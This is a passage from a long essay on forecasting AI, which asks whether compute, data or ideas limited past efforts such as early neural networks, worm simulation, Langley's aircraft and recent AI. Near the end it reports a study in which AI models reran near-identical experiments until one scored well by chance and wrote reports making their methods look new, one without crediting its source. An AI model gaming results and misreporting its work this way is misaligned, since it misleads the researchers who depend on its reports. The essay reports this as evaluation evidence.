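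The original network had 9,760 adjustable numbers and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 pixels square. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network then misread 5.0% of 2,007 test digits. Karpathy's copy trained in 90 seconds on a laptop and misread 4.1%. The error rates differ partly because the original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy had to shrink digits from a later collection.

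He then changed the methods but kept the images and the size of the network almost the same. A different measure of error and a newer rule for adjusting the network reduced the test errors from 82 to 72. Training on copies of each image shifted by up to one pixel reduced them to 43. Switching off a random quarter of the units in one part of the network during training, and using a simpler type of unit, reduced them to 32. In a separate run, he kept the 1989 methods and used 50,000 images.

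| Training images | 1989 methods | Modern methods |
|---|---|---|
| 7,291 | 82 errors (4.1%) | 32 errors (1.6%) |
| 50,000 | 54 errors (2.7%) | 24 errors (1.2%) |

The methods' share of the improvement depends on whether they or the extra data are added first. If the methods come first, they remove 50 errors and the data then remove 8. If the data come first, they remove 28 and the methods then remove 30. The drop from 32 to 24 errors when the data are added second is also small enough to be partly luck.

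Both improvements needed more compute. The modern methods took almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly twelve days on the 1989 workstation. The run with 50,000 images went through them 100 times, about thirty times as many presentations as in 1989, and would have taken the workstation three months. Karpathy could test an idea within minutes. LeCun's group could have fitted only about thirty twelve-day runs into a year, so they would have been slow to find even the improvements that would have worked on their machine.

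Some modern ideas did not help. Karpathy built a tiny image Transformer that used about as many operations as the 1989 design, and it did worse. Others, such as techniques for stabilising the training of very deep networks, matter only when the network is much larger. He concluded that someone sent back to 1989 would soon have run out of ways to improve the system without a bigger computer.

Neural networks read digits well by the 1990s but did little with ordinary photographs for two decades. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits backpropagation with letting LeCun train networks deep enough to read real handwriting. Image recognition showed from 2012 on that Bostrom was wrong to say in 1998 that backpropagation did not scale well. A forecaster of the 1990s could have made the same kind of mistake by reasoning that the method was known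 and had been tried, so it must be at fault. By Karpathy's rough count, the image collections of 2022 held a hundred million times more pixels than LeCun's, and the networks did about ten million times more operations per image, but the basic procedure was the one from 1989.

Compute still wasn't the only obstacle. On the task that LeCun's network was built for, better methods helped more than a sevenfold increase in data. For recognising photographs, small networks had too little of everything, and Karpathy did not test how far modern methods could take them. The obstacle depended on the goal, so a forecaster who correctly identified what limited the digit reader would have been misled about recognising photographs.

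### A simulated worm

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete diagram of their connections in 1986. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) recounts more than 25 years of attempts to turn the diagram into a working simulation. None has met the article's reasonable standard for success, which is that the simulated worm should respond to a poke or a light as a real one would, and keep behaving like a real worm without its errors piling up.

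A lack of compute cannot be the reason. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that simulating one mouse neuron in moderate detail takes no more than about 4 million FLOP/s. At that rate, the worm's 302 neurons would take at most about 1.2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, and each Macintosh in Virginia Tech's 2004 cluster could do several times that. Worm neurons may need more detail, but Zanichelli and colleagues judge that ordinary consumer hardware is easily enough for a worm simulation.

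In October 2026, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi reported in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* that they had put a model of all 302 of the worm's neurons on a single chip that Intel designed to imitate nerve cells. It ran between 514 and 1,211 times faster than the usual software. But they checked its output against that software and not against a living worm, so the chip runs the same imperfect model faster.

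The diagram records which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another, how easily each one fires, or how any of this changes when the worm learns. For decades the only way to measure these things was to place an electrode on each neuron by hand, which is feasible for about three neurons at once, so modellers guessed the missing values. In 2004 a Japanese group used machine learning to find values that made its virtual worm flinch when poked, but the worm did little else.

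The diagram may also be missing whole channels of communication. Neurons in the worm influence each other through more than 300 kinds of small protein-like molecules, which can act on cells that the neuron releasing them does not touch. When researchers activated neurons one at a time and watched the others, covering 23,433 pairs, the signals often took routes that no one would have predicted from the diagram. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation includes these molecules yet. No one has recorded more than about half the worm's neurons at once.

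Worm simulations have made some progress. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, links 136 simulated neurons to a simulated body in real time and reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards food. Its makers could check only five of the neurons against electrode recordings. OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a simulation of crawling with all 302 neurons, and the project's roadmap lists a standard run of 15 milliseconds.

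Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model is right. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) reports an experiment that connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fruit fly body and trained an additional network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked convincingly, even though worms have no legs. The same caution applies to the demonstrations that spread online in September 2026, in which a fly's wiring diagram appeared to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and that one player had been trained on a single track and could not play others.

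A forecaster who saw ample compute and repeated failure would have correctly concluded that something else was missing. It would have been much harder to identify what was missing or predict how long it would stay missing. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was starting a worm project at MIT, thought that a new technique for controlling neurons with light would provide the measurements. He wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, and it was still open in 2025.

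The failure may have been only weak evidence against Dalrymple's view that the tools of 2011 were good enough, because Dalrymple dropped the project in 2012 and few others were attempting anything like it. Suppose someone gave the view a 50% chance of being right, and took "Extremely Surprised" to mean a 5% chance of failure by 2020 if it was. Suppose also that failure had a 90% chance if better tools were needed. If the project was certain to get a fair test, its failure lowers the view's probability from 50% to about 5%. But if the chance of a fair test was only 20%, and failure was certain without one, then failure had an 81% chance if the view was right and a 98% chance if better tools were needed. In that case the view's probability falls only to about 45%.

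Lack of effort is a serious rival explanation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulating brains of any kind, and no institute has the full range of skills that the worm requires. So far, then, the case shows only that compute was not the obstacle. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposes activating neurons one at a time and in groups while recording how the whole nervous system responds. If somebody did this on a large scale and the simulation then worked, that would confirm that the obstacle was a lack of data.

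The worm case is also relevant to the compute thresholds for emulating a human brain, because those thresholds assume a good enough scan. People have had enough compute to emulate the worm for over twenty years and a scan of it for twice as long, but the scan was not good enough.

### Langley's engine

In 1903 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had the best aircraft engine in the world. Smithsonian magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly* quotes a letter in which his assistant, Charles Manly, reported that it weighed 120 pounds and delivered 52 horsepower. Langley's unmanned models had already flown more than half a mile. But when he launched the full-size machine, the Aerodrome, from the roof of a houseboat on 7 October, it fell into the Potomac. On the second attempt, on 8 December, it broke up as it left the catapult. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew with an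 engine of about 12 horsepower.

Engine power had not held others back either. *Efforts at Powered Flight During the Last Decade Before the Wright Brothers* describes the French inventor Clément Ader's first full-size aircraft, which had a steam engine that produced 10 to 12 horsepower and was considerably lighter than the Wrights' engine.

People drew at least two conclusions from Langley's failure at the time, and both look mistaken. Two days after the first launch, a New York Times editorial predicted that a working flying machine was one to ten million years away, but one flew 69 days after the editorial. Langley blamed the launching gear, which witnesses had seen catch on the machine, and insisted that the Aerodrome had never had a chance to fly, or in the terms used above, that it had not been a fair test.

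In 1914 the Smithsonian hired the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss to test Langley's excuse. Curtiss was a poor choice, because he was fighting the Wrights over their patent and stood to gain if an earlier machine could fly. The Smithsonian announced that Langley's machine could fly. Much later, its secretary published Orville Wright's list of the changes Curtiss's team had made and accepted it as accurate. *The 1914 Tests Of The Langley "Aerodrome"* (Abbot, 1942) sets out the original and modified machines side by side. Curtiss's team had given the wings new ribs, reinforced spars and different bracing, and the pilot new controls. Even with these changes, the longest hop with Langley's engine lasted about five seconds.

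The evidence that the structure was too weak is strong. In 1915 the team replaced one of the added supports with a single post like Langley's, and the rear wings folded up during an attempted take-off, with no catapult involved. NASA engineers who tested the restored wings in 1981 thought it highly probable that the wings had twisted and failed under load. In 2004 two researchers at the University of Toronto tested models of the wings in a wind tunnel and found that the launch loads exceeded what the structure could bear. The curator Peter Jakab told Smithsonian magazine that Langley had not understood how steeply the loads grow with the size of the aircraft, so his success with small models misled him. Monash University's history of the project says that he spent too much time on propulsion and too little on these stresses.

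The evidence that control was an obstacle is more indirect, since the 1903 machine never flew long enough to need controlling. Langley relied on the upward angle of the wings to keep it level from side to side. His pilot could steer with a rudder under the frame and adjust the tail with a slow, self-locking wheel. The Wrights could twist the wings and turn the rudder together to correct a roll. In 1914, even with Curtiss's controls and an 80-horsepower engine, no pilot turned the Aerodrome by more than a few degrees. If the wings had held in 1903, poor control would probably have been the next problem, and the pilot had no safe way to land.

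It isn't certain that Langley had enough power. His engine gave 52 horsepower in 1903 but only about 35 by 1914, which could not keep the altered and heavier machine in the air, though 80 horsepower could. The 1903 engine was more than four times as powerful as the Wrights' and would have been ample for a machine like theirs, but Langley's wings and propellers wasted much more of its power.

### When failure points to the right obstacle

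In all four cases, the bare fact of failure left room for a wrong diagnosis.

| Case | What a forecaster might have concluded | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chess on desktops, 1997–2006 | The machines are too slow | A better program would have been enough |
| Neural networks after 1989 | The method does not scale | It did, with more data and compute and refined methods |
| Worm simulation since 1986 | Something other than compute is missing | Correct, and measurements are the likeliest candidate |
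| Langley's Aerodrome, 1903 | Flight is hopeless, or the launcher was at fault | The wings were too weak, and control was poor |

As with the compute threshold, ruling out an ingredient as the obstacle takes independent evidence that there was enough of it. For flight, this evidence came within days, when the Wrights succeeded with less power. For the worm, counting the neurons nearly settles the question. For chess, the evidence took more than twenty years, because nobody could know what a 1997 desktop could do until somebody had written the better program. A forecaster of human-level AI is in a position closer to the chess forecaster's, but has estimates of the brain's computing power instead of a working program.

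Finding out what was missing took different evidence, mostly details of how the attempts failed. Langley's wings folded, which pointed to the structure. Worm modellers had to invent values that nobody had measured, which pointed to missing data. For the digit reader, finding the obstacle took a controlled experiment. Knowing only that the attempts failed, or how many times, would not have revealed any of this. Langley's second launch used essentially the same wings as the first, so it added little evidence.

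A failure may also reveal only the first of several obstacles. Stronger wings alone would not have given Langley a useful aircraft, and a complete set of measurements may not be enough to simulate the worm. A forecaster can then identify the first obstacle correctly and still expect success far too early, as Dalrymple perhaps did.

### The bias in choosing settled cases

These cases are a biased sample of failures. Three were included because somebody eventually succeeded, which showed what had been missing. Choosing cases this way excludes problems that remain unsolved or can't be solved, which makes it seem as if every missing ingredient is eventually found. The worm is the one case where nobody has succeeded yet, so its diagnosis is the least certain.

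Testing modern programs on old machines introduces a bias of its own, because the test only works for programs that fit on the machine. Hippke noted that some computers of the 1990s could not have run larger neural networks, and that no algorithm, however good, would let an Atari drive a car. The experiment is therefore impossible for the tasks where compute matters most, and the results we have probably make algorithms look more important than they were. Famous stories have the same bias, since people tell how Langley lost to the Wright brothers despite his more powerful engine more often than they tell of an inventor who only needed a bigger one.

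A fairer test would start with a list of failures compiled at some past date, along with what each expert then thought was missing. It would then follow every item on the list, including those that are still failures today.

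## Applying the steps to AI from 2005 to 2026

We can apply the same steps to the record of AI since 2005, but with two different thresholds. For the early years, we test Moravec's claim that 10^14 operations per second are enough to run a human-level AI. For the latest years, we test the claim that lifetime compute, about 10^24 FLOP, is enough to train one.

### Supercomputers without AI, 2005 to 2012

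When Bostrom looked for a breakthrough in 2005 and 2008 and found none, supercomputers had only just passed the low estimates of the brain's speed. By 2012 the fastest machine had exceeded Moravec's figure for seven years, but almost no AI researcher could use one like it. Blue Gene/L and Roadrunner belonged to the nuclear weapons laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos, where Moravec had said supercomputers always went.

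The checklist puts a rough number on this. Suppose there was a 10% chance that AI researchers had real access to such machines, 60% that the machines suited their programs, 50% that someone tried a method able to use the speed, 20% that there was time for many experiments, and 30% that seven years were enough. The chance of a fair test is then

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.2%.

Even if the true figure was ten times higher, someone certain of Moravec's threshold should have expected the seven years to end without human-level AI. Chalmers therefore needed other evidence for his 2010 judgment that the bottleneck was software. Some evidence appeared in 2012, but it pointed partly against that judgment.

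### The image-recognition result of 2012

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a neural network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It had 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. In that year's ImageNet contest, the network's five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

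The compute involved was small. One pass of a picture through the network takes about 1.4 × 10^9 FLOP, and learning from it takes about three times as much, because the program also works backwards through the network to correct it. The network went through the pictures about ninety times, so the total was

1.4 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP.

At full speed, Blue Gene/L could have done that many operations in half an hour in 2005. In this sense enough compute had existed for seven years, but price was the obstacle. The two cards ran at about 10^12 FLOP/s and cost roughly $1,000. At the price per FLOP/s of Virginia Tech's 2004 cluster, the same speed would have cost about $600,000. Few people would have spent that on a method that most computer vision specialists had dismissed.

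Moravec forecast that 10,000 MIPS would be enough to find objects in clutter. That figure was about right for running a program such as AlexNet, but far too low for developing one. A machine of that speed does about 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s by Grace's rule of thumb, so it could have run AlexNet on six pictures a second, but training the network on it would have taken about twenty months.

A shortage of data is an equally plausible obstacle. The pictures came from ImageNet, a collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began planning in 2006 and that eventually held more than 14 million images labelled by hand. A network with 60 million adjustable numbers can memorise a small collection, and AlexNet tended to do this even with 1.2 million pictures. But data alone was not enough. Teams using older methods had the same pictures from the first contest in 2010, and their error rates stayed above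 25%.

The third candidate is new training techniques. AlexNet used a simpler type of unit. In a smaller test, a network with these units reached the same error rate six times faster than one with the traditional type. AlexNet also used dropout, which Karpathy later tried on the digit reader. Dropout switches off random units to keep a network from relying on memorised combinations. The simpler units saved compute, and dropout made up for a shortage of data. Both techniques were recent, but AlexNet's basic design and backpropagation dated from the 1980s.

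When a journal reprinted the paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues (2017) wrote that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and far more computation. They said many researchers had wrongly concluded that the networks were too hard to train from a random starting point. Their explanation deserves some weight because it gives less credit to the techniques they had introduced. They had also predicted in the original paper that their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". Later networks did improve with both, though new designs helped too.

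The timing also supports compute and data as the explanation. The graphics cards went on sale in late 2010, the year of the first contest, and the breakthrough came within two years. If the main thing missing had been a rare idea, its arrival so soon after the hardware and the pictures would be a coincidence. Compute and data together were probably the limiting obstacle to recognising photographs, and the techniques reduced how much of each was needed.

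### Growing training runs, 2012 to 2022

Between AlexNet in 2012 and GPT-3 in 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs grew from 4.5 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a factor of more than 600,000, or about 5.3-fold a year. At the pace Sevilla and colleagues found for the years before 2010, it would have grown only 24-fold over the same period. Most of the difference came from developers' willingness to spend more. AlexNet ran on about a thousand dollars' worth of cards, while GPT-3 cost millions to train.

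Abilities grew with compute. Understanding AI gives the scores of successive OpenAI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4, in 2023, 86.4%. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 comes closest to isolating the effect of size, because OpenAI kept nearly the same design and made the model about a hundred times larger. But GPT-3 also learned from much more text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of compute from that of data. OpenAI had also changed its methods by the time it built GPT-4.

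AI has also improved with training compute held roughly fixed. Epoch AI points out that gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does substantially better on the same exam. Epoch AI estimates from a series of such models that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year. So software also limited what AI could do in 2020, even though scaling up the existing software was working.

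In the example with A, B and C, steady improvement from a fixed method raised the chance that only compute was missing, at some threshold, from 46% to 72%. The record of 2012 to 2020 resembles that pattern but justifies a smaller increase, because it would also be likely if data had been the obstacle. The absence of human-level AI in those years adds almost no evidence, because training runs didn't pass the lifetime-compute threshold until 2022.

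### How Cotra's forecast turned out

Cotra made her forecast in the middle of this growth. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that effective compute then grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, which happens to match her forecast for effective compute. Over six years, the difference between her forecast and the actual growth in effective compute compounds to a factor of about 700. This is roughly the product of a factor of 5 from faster growth in physical compute and a factor of 150 from faster algorithmic progress.

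The mistake about algorithms was in Cotra's estimate of how fast they would improve. She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who took six image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. The last needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet itself, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra lowered this to about 30%. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, whereas nobody could yet measure the compute needed for an AI that would transform the economy. She said she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

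Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with most of the possible efficiency gains already made. The frontier had more room for improvement, and efficiency there tripled each year. Algorithms were therefore a larger part of what AI lacked in 2020 than the leading forecast assumed, and people could supply that part quickly.

This account is tentative because the threefold rate is uncertain. The estimates Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its newsletter gives a guess of about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Over six years, a twofold rate gives a factor of 64 and a tenfold rate a factor of a million. Some of the estimates also assume that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill showed that dropping this assumption could make the rate in one well-known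 paper up to nine times slower.

The date of 2030 came from putting the measured rates into Davidson's later version of Cotra's model. It doesn't confirm her approach either, because nobody knows yet whether the date is right. It matches what many forecasters currently believe, but they looked at much of the same evidence.

Alexander also disagrees with Yudkowsky's defenders about whether the method changed. From 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before they answer. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from which attempts succeed. It let models improve by using more compute on each answer, which Cotra's forecast left out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its combined index of many tests began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time these models appeared. Alexander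 considers this a kink in the trend, too small to count as the paradigm change that Yudkowsky expected. Even if he is right, the new method brought large gains without a matching increase in the size of training runs, so some of what was missing in 2023 was an idea.

### Past a lifetime of compute, 2022 to 2026

GPT-4's training used about twenty times lifetime compute, a year after training runs first passed that amount. What models can now do would have sounded like human-level AI to many people in 2005. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reported that a Claude model, with no human input, had found the core of a new algorithm that refutes a central assumption about how hard logic problems are. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with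 Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain proof-checking software, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, while physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%.

These results are hard to reconcile with Deutsch's prediction that programs trained on testable objectives will never produce new explanations. A defender could answer that a computer can check a proof, and that explaining something nobody understands is a different kind of work, but that answer makes the prediction much narrower than it sounded in 2019.

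Despite these achievements, nobody has built human-level AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's combined index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

So is the failure since 2022 evidence against lifetime compute as a threshold? The test was much fairer than the one that ended in 2012. Researchers certainly had the machines. One might give 95% to the machines suiting the work, 95% to someone trying methods able to use the compute, 80% to there being enough for many experiments and 40% to four years being enough. The product is 29%. If a fair test would have succeeded four times in five, the likelihood of failure is

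1 – 0.29 × 0.8 = 0.77.

Someone who in 2022 gave a 50% chance that lifetime compute is enough, and who thinks failure was certain if it isn't, should now give about 43%. The drop is modest because four years is a short time. Visible progress over those years was also rapid enough that it may well outweigh the failure as evidence.

### What drove the recent gains

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), which discusses the announcement, backslashN says this figure includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov notes there that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models. Many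 Claude models therefore used far less than the 4 × 10^26 FLOP that the earlier trend implied for the largest training runs of 2026.

Kaplan's data include something close to a controlled comparison. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, twelve points more than GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the lower pretraining loss. Better reinforcement learning is the obvious explanation in both cases, though Anthropic did not test all the models in the same way.

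Pretraining has improved as well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The logarithm of the models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. According to Radar Digital, measures of capability did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

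Many algorithmic improvements depend on scale, so an increase in compute can look like better software. Epoch AI reports that two changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, account for most of the estimated 20,000-fold gain in efficiency since the LSTM, and that both help more in larger training runs.

Davidson (2026) shows in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the size of this error depends on how a company calculates its efficiency gain. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the apparent efficiency gain is 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests its 2026 methods with 10^25 FLOP, it might find that they match what the 2025 methods would have achieved with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP,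 a 2.5-fold gain. Companies probably compare models only months apart, so Davidson expects the overestimate to be small.

The sizes of the runs suggest the same for Kaplan's claim. A run of 10^26 FLOP is five times as large as GPT-4's. If a new method's advantage grew with scale as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, that increase in size would roughly double it (5^0.42 ≈ 2). At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved a thousandfold in the three years since GPT-4, so scale could account for only a small part of that improvement. Better data may account for a lot. Epoch AI thinks it is the more likely explanation for the past year, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

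凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. If he is right, 10^26 FLOP was enough in 2026 for a company with Anthropic's methods but might not have been for others.

But compute still matters, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The training runs stayed small while spending on everything around them rose sharply. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. H100 chips that rent for $2 an hour and run at 40% of their peak would do 10^26 FLOP for about $140 million. If only half of that quarter's spending went to research, that half would have paid for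 about 35 runs of that size.

In the terms used for past decades, training compute was no longer the obvious obstacle at Anthropic, but research compute may have been, as Tadepalli argues in discussing the company's recent acceleration. METR, which tests AI models, attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers get more done will also buy more compute for their experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. Anthropic's annual rate of spending grew 92-fold. By the formula Tadepalli uses, which comes from a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a rise of that size in research compute would make software progress almost eight times faster with the same labour. Nobody reports a speed-up that large, so either later ideas take many more experiments to find, or the formula gives compute too much weight.

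### Three diagnoses of the remaining gaps

People learn a new game or a new job from far fewer examples than models need, and they keep learning as they work. A released model can keep notes, but its developers usually have to retrain it to change what it has learned. Robots can't yet do housework in an unfamiliar home the way a person would. Models have had little success at inventing new training methods, at least when researchers check the results closely.

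Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that these gaps call for new ideas. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said AI was now returning to research with much bigger computers. His main evidence was that models generalise dramatically worse than people. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP has used a hundred human lifetimes' worth of compute and has still needed vastly more text than any child hears. Part of the explanation may be that evolution prepared the child's brain, but in that case developers are missing whatever evolution put there.

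In 2026, models proved famous conjectures without being able to learn the way a child does. Sutskever may be right about what present models need for human-like learning, but they may not need it for most cognitive work.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects the present course to be enough. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argued that if the steady improvement of the past decade continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic's progress is probably already at least twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research, and that a naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up feeds the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. If AI systems can find the new ideas that are needed, the need for them is not a reason to expect a long wait.

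The roboticist Ken Goldberg blames a lack of data for the shortcomings of household robots. In *Science Robotics* in August 2025, Goldberg described a "100,000-year data gap". A person would need about that long to read the text that a large language model learns from, and there is no comparable record of robots handling objects. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then collecting data from them as they work. Moravec had hoped in 1998 that a commercial robot industry would do this.

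This diagnosis is the easiest of the three to quantify. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would gather 100,000 years of experience in ten years, and a million would do it in five weeks. The conversion is rough, because a year of reading and a year of folding laundry needn't teach the same amount. But if such a fleet is built and the robots remain clumsy, that will count against Goldberg's explanation. Until then, the failure of household robots is little evidence about whether today's learning methods are good enough for them.

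### Was the test of AI researchers fair?

Cotra's extrapolation depends on AI systems being able to do research, and the evidence that they can is mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains in the relevant skills, which are also becoming harder to measure. In a more direct test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The existing technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

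Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently using methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then wrote reports that made their methods look new and effective. If someone had claimed that these models lacked only compute to do such research, these attempts would meet some of the checklist's conditions for a fair test of that claim but not others.

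| Condition | What the models had | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each | Yes |
| Suited to the work | The same type of chip that developers use for training | Yes |
| Methods able to use the compute | Some of the compute went on near-identical reruns | Partly |
| Many experiments | About $6,000 worth at $2 an hour | Doubtful |
| Enough time for trial and error | One project with one target | Doubtful |
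| Needed data | Starting code and an existing method, but no internet | Mostly |

The wasted reruns count against the models, since choosing good experiments is part of the skill being tested. The small budget is a better excuse, because it is less than a month's pay for a researcher earning $100,000 a year, and useful methods in industry often come from far more experiments than it would pay for.

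The choice of target also biases the comparison. Owen and Bye compared the models with a published success, and nobody knows how many human teams would have matched it with the same 3,000 hours. If a typical team had a 10% chance, two such teams would both fail 81% of the time, so the models' two failures would hardly distinguish them from ordinary researchers. The misleading reports are stronger evidence of a difference, if human teams seldom write such reports.

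Owen and Bye then tested models that had access to the supposedly missing idea. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised details of the SDPO paper during training. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several experiments went badly. In another run, Fable 5 was given the full text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result, so for this task an idea was not the only thing missing.

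Epoch AI plans to expand the test and repeat it on later models. The test would show more if several human teams attempted the same task with the same number of hours, and if some of the models got ten times as many. If the extra hours closed most of the gap, the obstacle would have been a lack of research compute. If the models used them for more lucky reruns, the obstacle would have been something else.
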